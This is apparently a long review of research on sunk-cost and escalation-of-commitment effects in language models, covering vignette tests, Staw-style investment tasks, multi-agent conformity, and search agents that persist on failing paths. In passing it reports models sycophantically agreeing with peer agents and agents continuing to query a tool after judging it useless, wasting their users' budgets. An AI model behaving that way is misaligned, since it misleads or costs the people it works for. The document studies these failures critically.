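In both versions of the story, Bose told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which nearly gives away the answer. The null result still has some value, because people often continue when the prospects are poor. Arkes and Blumer's students knew that a rival was selling a better plane, and most chose to finish theirs anyway. But the students had to work out what the rival plane meant for the decision.

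The zeros suggest that the decision was not close. If the model had continued about half the time in both versions, the two counts out of 160 would match exactly in only about 4% of cells. They matched in nine of the twelve cells, so the model almost certainly gave the same answer to a given story nearly every time, presumably to stop.

A test like this is insensitive to small effects. Let d be the model's score for "continue" minus its score for "stop", so that at temperature 1 it continues with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Suppose that mentioning the investment adds 1 to d. This raises the probability of continuing from 50% to 73% if the model was evenly split, but only from 0.25% to 0.67% if d started at −6 because stopping was clearly right. In 160 answers, the second change would raise the expected number of continuations from 0.4 to 1.1, which would be indistinguishable from no effect.

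Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found this kind of shift even when a model's answers were unanimous. They tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. They gave it Arkes and Blumer's problem and an edited version, each with and without the prior investment and with the answers in both orders. Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 responses, so the prior investment had no effect on its choices. But adding the prior investment raised the probability Jev gave to investing from 1.00% to 5.92% or 7.12% in the original problem, depending on the order of the answers, and from 0.00% to 9.16% or 9.39% in the edited version.

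In the original problem, that is an increase of about 1.8 to 2.0 in d. The same increase would raise the probability of investing in an evenly balanced decision from 50% to about 87%. This is speculative, since Imperatrice and colleagues did not give Jev a balanced decision and the increase might be smaller there.

Some of the rise may also come from how close the plane is to completion, which differs between Arkes and Blumer's two stories.

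gpt-oss-120B is also unlikely to have a hidden shift as large as Jev's on Bose's stories. Jev always returns its most probable option, so it never chooses an option with a 7% probability. gpt-oss-120B's answers are sampled at random from its probabilities, so a 7% chance of continuing would produce about 11 continuations in 160 at temperature 1, and somewhat fewer at 0.7. Bose would have noticed them, but could have missed a much smaller shift.

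Whether such shifts matter depends on how the model is used. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically only when the model assigns that option a probability of at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a human, even though the model's preferred answer would stay the same.

Bose suggests that the sunk-cost effect may be missing because loss aversion, pride and anticipated regret have no direct counterpart in a text-only task, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish this. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the advice in the prompt. The twelve cells also cover a narrow range of situations, because the textbook and invented versions each use a single fixed scenario.

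### Leaving the prospects open, or making them equal

In Bose's stories, expected income minus remaining cost (R − C in the plane example) is clearly less than what stopping would earn (S). Two other kinds of story would test different things.

If the story leaves out the prospects, the model has to estimate them, and past spending can reasonably affect the estimate. A higher continuation rate would then mix a sunk-cost effect with an inference about R. Asking the model for the plane's chance of success would not fully separate the two, because the choice itself could raise the estimate, as it could have for Arkes and Blumer's students.

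If the story makes R − C equal to S, no such guess is needed. Suppose that $1 million would pay for either finishing the plane or a new radar system, and that either option would certainly bring in $3 million on the same date. The maximiser is indifferent, so even a weak effect of past spending could change the choice rate a lot.

Choosing the plane because of past spending would cost the company nothing, so the result would show that the spending affects the model's choice, but not that it leads to a costly mistake. To test whether the model would still choose the plane at a loss to the company, researchers could lower the plane's income in steps, to $2.9 million, $2.8 million and so on, and record where the model switches to the radar system. If it switches at $2.9 million without the prior investment and at $2.5 million with it, the investment leads the model to accept about $400,000 less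 income from the plane.

The control version should also keep the plane 90% complete, so that how close the plane is to completion cannot explain the difference. In that version, a government grant could have paid for the earlier work, much as Arkes and Blumer made the ski trips free in one of their versions.

### Two batteries that report a bias

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 test cases per bias across 200 management scenarios. *CogBias* reuses this dataset and lists sunk cost as one of its biases, but the relevant item tests escalation of commitment. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates how strongly it intends to change that decision, from 0% to 100%. The decision is the model's own in the control version and someone else's in the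 treatment version.

Both versions include the past decision, so there is no control condition without it. The item measures the effect of responsibility, as in Staw's experiment and in the work of Barkett and colleagues (see "Investment decisions with responsibility, colleagues and personal stakes"). A model could be strongly influenced by sunk costs and still score 0 if it treated its own decisions and other people's the same way.

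The score for each test case is

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means bias. If a model's intention to change is 60% for its own decision and 70% for someone else's, the score is 10/70 ≈ 0.14. With answers of 10% and 20%, the same gap gives 0.5, so the score cannot be read as a difference in percentage points. Malberg and colleagues found an average of 0.07 across the 20 models, with 0.12 for GPT-4o, compared with an average of 0.41 for framing. This is weak evidence of escalation, and no evidence about sunk costs as such.

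The battery's mental-accounting item, which follows Tversky and Kahneman's theatre-ticket problem, is closer to a sunk-cost test. In one version, the model has irrecoverably lost an investment and decides whether to make the same investment again. In the other, it has lost an equal amount in an unrelated way and decides whether to make the investment for the first time. The loss and the future choice are the same in both versions, so different answers show that the model treats the two losses differently. GPT-4o had a high score of 0.74. But because both versions include a loss, the item cannot measure how a loss affects the decision compared with no loss.

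In an older test, described in *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 a story about a blackjack player who has $500 in chips and loses $150 in 20 minutes. Each model had to choose between staying at the table and moving to another one. The test had no comparison of any kind. The researchers asked each model to act as a human participant and explain its reasoning, then classed answers as "elaborate" (based on statistical reasoning) or "intuitive". They report 82% for GPT-4o on this item, say that Gemma 2 did better than the other two, and rank Llama 3.1 last overall.

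It is unclear what those results measure. The sample answers mention no difference in the odds at the two tables, and if the rules are the same, moving does not change the odds. Staying and moving also both mean continuing to gamble. In one run, Llama 3.1 rejected both options and proposed cashing out, which is the only way to abandon the game.

The models' explanations show the same problem. In one answer, Gemma 2 stayed because changing tables would not change the odds, which is sound reasoning. In another it moved, and its stated reason was the hope of "a change in momentum", a gambler's superstition. Llama 3.1 once gave a typical sunk-cost reason for staying, that it had already invested $500 in chips, although a player can cash in the chips that are left. Saeedi and colleagues describe no version of the question without the loss, so we can't tell how often the models would have stayed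 anyway.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares versions with and without a sunk cost, but it mainly tests whether models can predict individual people's answers. A digital twin is a model prompted with information about one person to answer as that person would. On the sunk-cost item, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was between −0.044 and 0.044 for all six models, including gpt-oss-120B. The twins' answers are therefore almost no help in predicting which people will show the effect. Correlations this low could occur whether or not the models show an effect on average, for instance if a model gives the same answer for nearly every twin.

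### Why the results disagree

| Test | What differs between versions | Stated prospects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose | Prior-investment sentence | Abandoning is more cost-effective | No effect on choices |
| Imperatrice and colleagues, original problem | Prior investment | A rival already sells a better plane | No effect on choices; probability of investing up 5–6 points |
| Malberg and colleagues, escalation item | Who made the past decision | Evidence that the decision was wrong | Average score of 0.07 |
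| Saeedi and colleagues | No second version | No difference in odds mentioned | 82% for GPT-4o |

Only the first two tests vary past spending, and in both it does not change the model's choice when stopping is clearly better. Pagliaro found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models, which is consistent with this. The positive result from Malberg and colleagues concerns responsibility, so it does not contradict these findings, and the casino results cannot be attributed to a sunk cost. The age of the models may also affect the results, since both batteries used models from 2024 or earlier, but none of these experiments tested the same item on both old and new models.

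Results may still differ even among tests that vary past spending. Imperatrice and colleagues cite He and Liu (2025), who found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and Chen and colleagues (2026), who found effects that varied in strength and direction between models and conditions.

None of the four tests in the table compared a model's decisions with and without a past investment while keeping future returns and the project's closeness to completion the same. Running that comparison with several wordings would show whether past spending can change a model's choice when the prompt does not already favour stopping. None of the tests gave people the same stories as the models, either.

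## Investment decisions with responsibility, colleagues and personal stakes

Barkett, Long and Kröger gave Staw's two-stage investment task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In this task, unlike in Bose's stories, the model can be responsible for the failing investment and isn't told which option has better prospects. The researchers ran 6,500 trials across four studies and gave the model a different role in each study.

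| Study | Trials | Model's role | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Decides alone | Gave a failing division $4.65 million of $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had |
| 2 | 2,000 | Advises an executive | Never supported reinvesting in the failing division |
| 3 | 500 | Deliberates with a second agent | Escalation in 46.2% of trials with one decision-maker and an adviser, and in 99.2% with two peers |
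| 4 | 2,000 | Plays an executive under personal pressure | Gave the failing division 68.95% of $50 million on average |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation in language models depends on context. They call their work the first investigation of the subject, although Malberg and colleagues had included an escalation item in their 2024 tests of 20 models.

### Deciding alone

Study 1 kept Staw's four conditions, with 500 trials in each. Either the model or a predecessor made the first investment, and the chosen division then did well or badly. After bad results, the model gave the division about 23% of the new money if it had made the first choice itself and 26% if a predecessor had. Staw's students, by contrast, put more into a failing division if they had picked it themselves (see "Sunk costs, prospect theory and the human experiments").

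Barkett and colleagues attribute the low allocations to rational cost-benefit logic. Armstrong and colleagues' objection to the human version applies here too, because the figures do not determine which split is best. Moving money towards the division with better recent results is a defensible but very simple rule. Białek and colleagues' Polish participants also followed it, so on this point the model resembles a recent human sample more than it resembles Staw's students. The effect of responsibility is small, at $530,000 or less than 3% of the budget, and comes from a single task.

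The study closest to a replication, Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), uses different stories. Kraishan gave seven models five of the escalation items written by Malberg and colleagues. The models included GPT-5.1 and versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Kraishan scored the shift in the average answer as a fraction of the answer scale. A positive score meant that a model stuck to its own decisions more than to other people's. The average score was −0.070, which on a scale from 0% to 100% is a shift of 7 percentage points towards revising the model's own decision. All seven models had negative averages.

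This result agrees with Study 1 but supports it only weakly. Kraishan treated the five items, not the thousands of answers, as the independent observations, and the result was not significant after correction for testing six biases (p = 0.197). It also has the opposite sign to the average of 0.07 that Malberg and colleagues found with the full set of items. Kraishan gives the newer models, the repeated sampling and the small selection of items as possible reasons for the difference, but cannot say which of them matters. Kraishan also suggests that training models to give answers people approve of may have pushed them past neutrality into the opposite bias. It seems equally possible that models revise "their own" mistakes because developers have trained them to accept correction readily. Neither idea has been tested directly.

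### Advising an executive

In Study 2, the model advised a vice-president who planned either to reinvest in the division chosen earlier or to switch to the other one, after either good or bad earlier results. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of trials across the four combinations of plan and results.

That figure is misleading because escalation is possible in only one of the four combinations, where the results were bad and the vice-president wanted to reinvest. The model supported reinvesting in none of the 500 trials of that prompt, which puts the true rate below about 0.8%.

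The published analysis of variance contains enough information to recover the other three rates. For a yes-or-no score and four equal groups, each sum of squares is 2,000 times the square of an effect. The reported sums of 77.62 for the results, 107.65 for the plan and 57.12 for their interaction therefore correspond to effects of 0.197, 0.232 and 0.169. Each group's rate is

0.26 ± 0.197 ± 0.232 ± 0.169,

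where the last sign is the product of the first two. Only one arrangement keeps all four rates between 0 and 1 and puts the zero in the right place.

| Earlier results | Vice-president's plan | Scored as support for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |

Nearly 95% of the "support" came from trials in which the vice-president had proposed switching, and most of it from trials in which the original division was doing well. This pattern would make sense if the score counted any advice to give the original division more than the vice-president planned. Warning against abandoning a successful division would then have counted as support for "escalation". Whatever the exact scoring rule was, the 26% is not comparable with human escalation rates. The zero is the useful result, but it provides little evidence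 about self-justification, because an adviser has no earlier decision of its own to defend.

### Two agents and one decision

Study 3 put two agents into the conversation. In one version, a vice-president decided alone after hearing from an adviser. In the other, two peers decided together. In every trial, the decision-makers were responsible for the first investment, which had produced bad results. Barkett and colleagues found escalation in 115 of 249 trials with a single decision-maker and in 249 of 251 trials with peers.

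If those counts mean what they appear to, this is the largest effect of social structure in the paper, and it is worrying for anyone who expects a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. The counts reproduce the reported test statistic (χ² = 174.77), but several signs suggest an error in the scoring or the reporting.

The results table gives the average share of money that went to the Consumer Products division as 0.462 with one decision-maker and 0.992 with peers. These are the same numbers as the escalation rates, written as decimals. Their average over all 500 trials would be 0.728, but the reported overall average is 0.487.

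The overall average also rules out the simplest scoring rule, under which a trial counts as escalation if Consumer Products gets more than half of the money. Consumer Products' average share was 0.487, so its average lead over the other division, as a fraction of the $20 million budget, was 2 × 0.487 − 1 = −0.026. The gap between the divisions, ignoring which was ahead, averaged $12.70 million, or 0.635 of the budget. The trials in which Consumer Products was behind must then contribute (0.635 + 0.026) / 2 = 0.33 to the average gap. The gap in any one trial cannot exceed the whole budget, so Consumer Products was behind in at least 33% of trials. The simplest rule would class all of these as free of escalation, but the researchers classed only 27.2% of trials that way.

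The escalation rates could still be correct if the failing division was Consumer Products in some trials and Industrial Products in others. In that case, the share going to Consumer Products does not measure escalation, and the results do not show how much money the failing division received under either structure. A peer group that gave the failing division 51% of the money and one that gave it everything might both count as escalating.

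The same passage contains a smaller error. Barkett and colleagues write that about 68 escalating trials would be expected in each condition if structure made no difference. With 364 escalating trials out of 500, the expected number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation.

The discussion is also inconsistent. It groups Study 3 with the first two as evidence of rational decision-making and describes the models as systematically moving money out of failing divisions. But a few paragraphs later, it presents the 99.2% as perhaps the paper's most concerning result for real deployments.

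Study 3 had no single-agent condition and no condition with good results. Its 46.2% escalation rate cannot be compared directly with Study 1's results, which are average allocations rather than escalation rates. It is therefore unclear whether an adviser raised escalation, lowered it or had no effect.

### Why peers might agree so readily

Research on groups of models may explain near-unanimous results. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano build stock portfolios and then exchange answers over seven rounds. At low temperatures, a modest initial lean towards American shares became a group consensus within one or two rounds, and returns fell relative to the world market. At higher temperatures, the initial lean had less influence.

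Okawa explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the average position of the group on a choice between two options, from −1 (all choose one) to +1 (all choose the other). From one round to the next,

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h) / T],

where J is the strength of the pull towards other agents' answers, h is each agent's own lean and T is the amount of randomness. Take J = 1 and a slight lean of h = 0.05. With T = 2, the group settles near m = 0.05, which is a split of about 52 to 48. With T = 0.5, the same lean grows each round until m is about 0.97, so that roughly 98% of agents choose the same option. The formula assumes a large group, and Okawa notes that the change from one pattern to the other is more gradual in small ones.

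Conformity could explain why two copies of o4-mini would rarely end up divided, but not why they would agree on the failing division. It amplifies whatever leaning the agents already have. In Study 1 the model leaned away from failing divisions, so conformity should have brought escalation close to zero. Something in the wording of the peer condition would first have had to reverse that leaning, and the experiment provides no way to check whether it did.

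In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate between copies of the same model often amplified errors, and that a single model working alone often did better on hard benchmarks. They attribute this to sycophancy (agreeing with others to please them) and to a collapse into consensus. Groups in which a single representative agent hears from others before it decides are also at risk. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that such an agent's accuracy fell when the opposing group was larger, when the peers were more capable and when their arguments were longer.

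Other comparisons favour flat teams over hierarchical ones. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), flat teams of models scored 5.26 points higher on average than hierarchical teams. The advantage was clear on two sets of reasoning and common-sense questions but not significant on two sets about social situations and implicit hate speech. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan (2026) had both kinds of team write business reports about 43 laptops. The flat teams' reports were more useful (d = 0.42) and clearer (d = 0.34). The hierarchical teams' first drafts were just as good, but they got worse when a manager agent sent them back for revision.

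Agachan concludes that a manager improves the work only when the manager can verify it, and otherwise does harm. Nobody can verify the right split in Staw's task, so by that reasoning a single decision-maker should have had no particular advantage over two peers. These studies used reports and benchmark questions, which are very different from an investment decision, so they do not refute Study 3. But they make it unlikely that Study 3's result reflects a general weakness of peer groups.

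A result from two agents may not hold for ten. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the strength and form of a group's bias changed nonlinearly with its size.

### An executive with a stake in the outcome

In Study 4, the model played an executive whose professional identity depended on Division A, which was failing. The scenario also included career pressure, a divorce and stock options tied to the division. When the model divided $50 million, it gave Division A 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

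The study did not include a version of the story without the pressures. Barkett and colleagues instead compared the average allocation with an even split and found a very large difference (Cohen's d = 2.00). An even split is an arbitrary baseline for this model, which gave failing divisions about a quarter of the money in Study 1. Using Study 1 as the baseline would make the effect look more than twice as large, but that comparison would also be unfair because the budget and the story changed too. A second test sorted the trials into four categories by allocation and compared the results with an expected 25% in each. The lowest category covers everything below 40% of the budget, while the next covers only 40% to 59%, so there is no reason to expect equal numbers of trials.

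Across the 2,000 trials, the model also mostly gave one of two answers to the same prompt, so the average reflects less variety than the number of trials suggests. The lower quartile and median allocations were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and maximum were both 83.60%. At least a quarter of the runs must therefore have given exactly 64.61%, and about another quarter exactly 83.60%.

The more serious problem is that the persona has good reasons to fund Division A that have nothing to do with past spending. Suppose that keeping $1 million in the division costs the company $100,000 in expected income but raises the expected value of the executive's options by $20,000. An agent that maximises the company's income would move the money, while one that maximises the executive's wealth would leave it. Neither decision depends on what the company has already spent on Division A; the difference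 comes from a conflict of interest. Career pressure works similarly, since Umphres's experiments suggest that persisting can improve an executive's reputation.

The model may also have funded the division because it was following instructions to play a person whose life revolves around that division. This matters in practice if companies give their agents elaborate identities, but it is different from a model becoming attached to money it has spent.

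Separating these possibilities would take at least four versions of the story, with and without the earlier investment and with and without the personal stake. The sunk-cost effect would be the difference the investment makes when the stake stays the same. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) includes a similar control. It places agents in a game about environmental policy, shows them the payoffs and compares their choices with and without a persona such as an industrialist. Personas can also change how models choose between gambles (see "Explanations for human-like and erratic answers").

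### Other models and other investment tasks

The four studies do show that o4-mini's allocations depend heavily on its role and setting. It gave a failing division under a quarter of the money when it had chosen that division itself, and more than two thirds when it played an executive with a personal stake. The differences are far too large to be random variation between runs, although the studies do not show which parts of the prompts caused them. All the results come from one model, and there is reason to doubt that others would behave the same way.

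*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of several models' persistence, using a game that psychologists designed to study the sunk-cost fallacy. Players fill fishing nets by collecting three kinds of sea animal, and the researchers measured how strongly players stayed committed to a goal. Most of the models differed from people in both the average and the spread of their results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures. Whether a study finds human-like persistence can therefore depend on which models it tests.

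Newer work on corporate decisions is closer to Staw's setting but does not test escalation. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five models move capital between business units after reading conflicting advice from four simulated executives. One part of the score measures whether a model takes past allocations into account, and penalises it for repeatedly overfunding a unit that cannot absorb more money. The models scored between 62 and 74 on this part. Their failures included following a single adviser and ignoring the company's history. Either could look like escalation or its opposite, depending on what the adviser or the history favoured.

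However, each model answered each of the 13 scenarios only once, and the benchmark does not vary who made the earlier allocations. Varying this and repeating the runs would test Study 1 on richer problems. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) manipulates work histories in tasks where agents search for information (see "Agents that keep working on a failing path").

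## Agents that keep working on a failing path

In a vignette such as Bose's, a single sentence describes the earlier investment, and that sentence made almost no difference to the model's choices. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to call next. Its earlier investment is instead the record of those calls, which stays in its context at every later step.

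Persistence alone is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect in an agent, because many things other than the effort already spent could cause it. An agent's record of its work can affect the next step in more ways than a sentence about money spent can. The record contains names, half-finished leads and old queries, and a model may pick these up again without giving any weight to the effort behind them. The agent also has to infer its prospects from the results so far, and it faces the decision to continue at every step, usually without anyone asking it to decide.

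### A fabricated history of failed searches

In the sunk-cost part of *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services try to isolate the effect of past work. They generated 200 collections of short documents about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads from the event to the curator's delegation, then to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and finally to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain, unrelated to the answer, leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics.

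The agent has 12 calls, each of which can search the collection or open a document. Before it starts, Xiao and Yu put 0, 2, 5 or 10 fabricated steps along the second chain into its context, formatted as the agent's own tool calls and results. These steps do not count toward the 12 calls. A neutral history, also ten steps and within 5% of the same length, covers unrelated documents from the same collection. Xiao and Yu count the agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its new searches returns mostly documents from the productive chain.

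Let p₀, p_N and p_D be the switching rates with no history, with the neutral history and with the ten-step dead end. Then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D).

Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of collections with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Having a long record in the context therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end itself accounts for the other 63.5.

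| Model | Drop due to dead-end content (points) | Switching after another's notes minus after own (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Seven models besides Qwen3-Next showed significant drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none. The average drop across all nine models is 14 points, but Qwen3-Next accounts for half of that, and the median drop is 7.5 points.

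The eight models other than Qwen3-Next switched every time, both with no history and with the neutral history. An agent needed only one productive search in 12 calls to count as switching, so one that wasted six calls on the dead end and then recovered would still count. MiniMax M2.5's zero means it always switched eventually, but it may have switched late.

Using 200 different collections makes it less likely that the result depends on a single wording. But they all come from the same template, and all the agents used the same simple keyword search.

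### Whose dead end it was

The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison. Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end steps as a summary with one line per step, and introduced it either as work the agent had already done or as a previous assistant's notes. None of the ten models in this test showed a detectable difference between the two introductions. The tenth model was Claude Fable 5, which was not in the main experiment because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool calls. For eight of the ten, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points either way.

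This is evidence against responsibility as the explanation for the persistence. If agents persisted to justify their own earlier decisions, as Staw thought people did, they should leave a path more readily when someone else had chosen it. The largest estimate, for Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction, with less switching after another assistant's notes (p = 0.056 before correction for multiple tests). Barkett and colleagues also found no sign of self-justification when a model made the investment decision alone.

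However, the comparison used written summaries, while the drops in the middle column came from full records of tool calls, which were always presented as the agent's own. If a summary barely discouraged switching, presenting it as the agent's own could make little difference.

### Other reasons for not switching

Words carried over from the history could produce the same result as a sunk-cost effect. An agent that has just read ten steps about the organising committee and Ilsa Kalvane may reuse those terms in its next query. A keyword search will then return more dead-end documents, even if the agent is trying something new. The neutral history cannot control for this, because Xiao and Yu left out the candidate answers and the titles of documents on either path.

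Xiao and Yu acknowledge a similar problem in another part of the paper, where the user suggests a wrong answer before the search begins. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, but they could not tell whether the model preferred that answer or was simply repeating the name.

The model may also be imitating its history, since language models tend to continue patterns in their context. In the dead-end history for the Norwick Trials, the second search follows up a name connected with the first, while in the neutral history it moves to an unrelated organisation. A model that continued these patterns would stay on the path after the dead-end history and try something new after the neutral one. The dead-end history also ends with a request to continue the investigation "from where you left off", which an agent might take as an instruction to stay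 on the path.

An agent that fails to switch has not necessarily persisted, because an agent that answers without searching again also counts as not having switched. The dead end leads to an organisation, Meridian Analytics, which is the kind of answer the question requires, so some agents may have accepted it and stopped.

Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps, which hints that the misleading names drive the effect rather than the amount of past work. Two steps are enough to put those names into the context, but if the amount of work were the cause, two steps should matter much less than ten. This is only suggestive, because the neutral control exists only for ten steps.

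### Dead ends of the agents' own making

In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu rigged the first five searches to favour dead-end documents, without fabricating anything. After that, they let the tool work normally within the same 12 calls. Many runs ended before a sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 199.

Switching was common among the runs that got that far. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of its 25 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in fewer than three quarters, at 49%.

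These histories were shorter and had no neutral control, so they don't show that fabricated dead ends harm Qwen3-Next while real ones don't. The few runs that reached a sixth search may also be the ones in which the agent was already exploring widely.

### Staying with a goal after a better one appears

The failed searches left the agent with nothing worth keeping. When quitting means giving up real progress, some persistence is sensible, and a test needs a way to determine how much. The fishing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* poses this problem. On each turn, players are offered crab, octopus and fish to fill a net. Taking more of the same kind adds to the net, while taking another kind empties it first. A full net earns a point. The offers change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so abandoning a half-full net is often the better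 choice.

Molinaro and colleagues, who adapted the game for language models, use a model that searches through possible future choices to calculate the value of abandoning the current goal, taking into account what is already in the net. The indifference point is the value of abandonment at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one who stays too long, and negative for one who leaves too early.

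| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The figures in the table are averages over 40 runs for each model. People stay too long, and some models stay even longer while others leave sooner. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, left too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so its indifference point is in theory infinite.

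When GPT-5 switched goals, it picked the best alternative about as often as people did, but it was slower to switch and filled fewer nets as a result. This is why it helps to measure the choice of a new goal separately from the decision to leave the old one. Qwen3 32B had nearly the same indifference point as Gemini 2.5 Pro but filled about five fewer nets, so a model can have a human-like persistence score and still play poorly overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also resemble people partly because it memorized the human data, which were public before the test.

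Claude Sonnet 4.5's fixation may come from a general tendency to repeat choices and have little to do with the contents of the net. It also repeated its choices in the paper's main experiment, where players choose a potion to brew on each trial and try to discover its recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous trial 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of trials. It would not have lost any stored progress by changing potions.

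### Judging a source useless and searching it again

An agent may stay on a failing path because it doesn't notice the failure, or it may notice and carry on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured agents' judgements and actions separately. Each agent had eight actions to answer a two-step factual question with a search tool. In some runs the tool failed and returned only paragraphs that belonged to other questions. The researchers recorded the agent's judgement by asking a copy of it whether the latest result was useful or useless, so that the question wouldn't influence what the agent did next.

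The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. After five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on its own in one of 284 such cases. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right in 114 of the 284 (40%), so it often already had the answer.

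The study's main measure compares runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | all results judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful).

Δ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, and zero for one that stops at a fixed step or a deadline. The four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without help. A negative Δ can be rational, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. But in a separate analysis that accounted for this, each further useless result made the three smaller models 1 to 2 points less likely to answer.

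Δ compares cases with the same number of steps, so it holds past effort roughly constant and cannot detect a sunk-cost effect. It identifies another cause of persistence, which is that an agent's conclusions about its evidence only weakly affect what it does. Such an agent would keep searching even if past effort had no influence on it.

The basic prompt did not mention the limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so further searching may have seemed to have no downside. Zhang and colleagues then tried a prompt that stated both. The three smaller models answered more often, but mostly with their last action, and when the limit was doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth action to answer. When shown a running count of useless results, they did not use it to decide when to stop.

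The reliable remedy was to have the surrounding software force the model to answer after five useless results in a row, instead of letting the model decide when to stop. With this limit, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over six patterns of working and failing tools, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start than when it had started failing later. But it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

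Agents abandoned a failing path more readily when they had an alternative. Given a backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched tools after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

### Letting another model decide when to quit

If an agent does not act on its own judgement, a second model could decide for it. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 computing tasks in a Linux terminal. At certain points, such as after repeated failed commands, a controller chose whether the agent should continue, investigate, recover or abandon the run. When the agent reported that it had finished, the controller could accept this or request a check. The controllers were a set of fixed rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Jev, the decision model that Imperatrice and colleagues tested.

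None of the three abandoned a run in 189 attempts. One task failed in all 15 of its attempts, each of which ran until it hit the time limit or the $1 spending cap. Jev raised the average cost by 19% and left the pass rate unchanged at 73.0%, partly because it kept prompting the agent to check work that was already correct. A placebo controller, which drew at random from Jev's usual mix of choices, cost about the same as no controller.

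In this case Jev's judgement was poor. Given a failing run and a passing one, it assigned the failing run a higher probability of abandonment only about 55% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The incentives may also have discouraged quitting, because Vats counted an abandoned run as a failure and the only benefit of abandoning it was a lower bill. The controllers had done none of the work themselves, so a need to justify it probably doesn't explain why they continued.

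### Chasing losses at a slot machine

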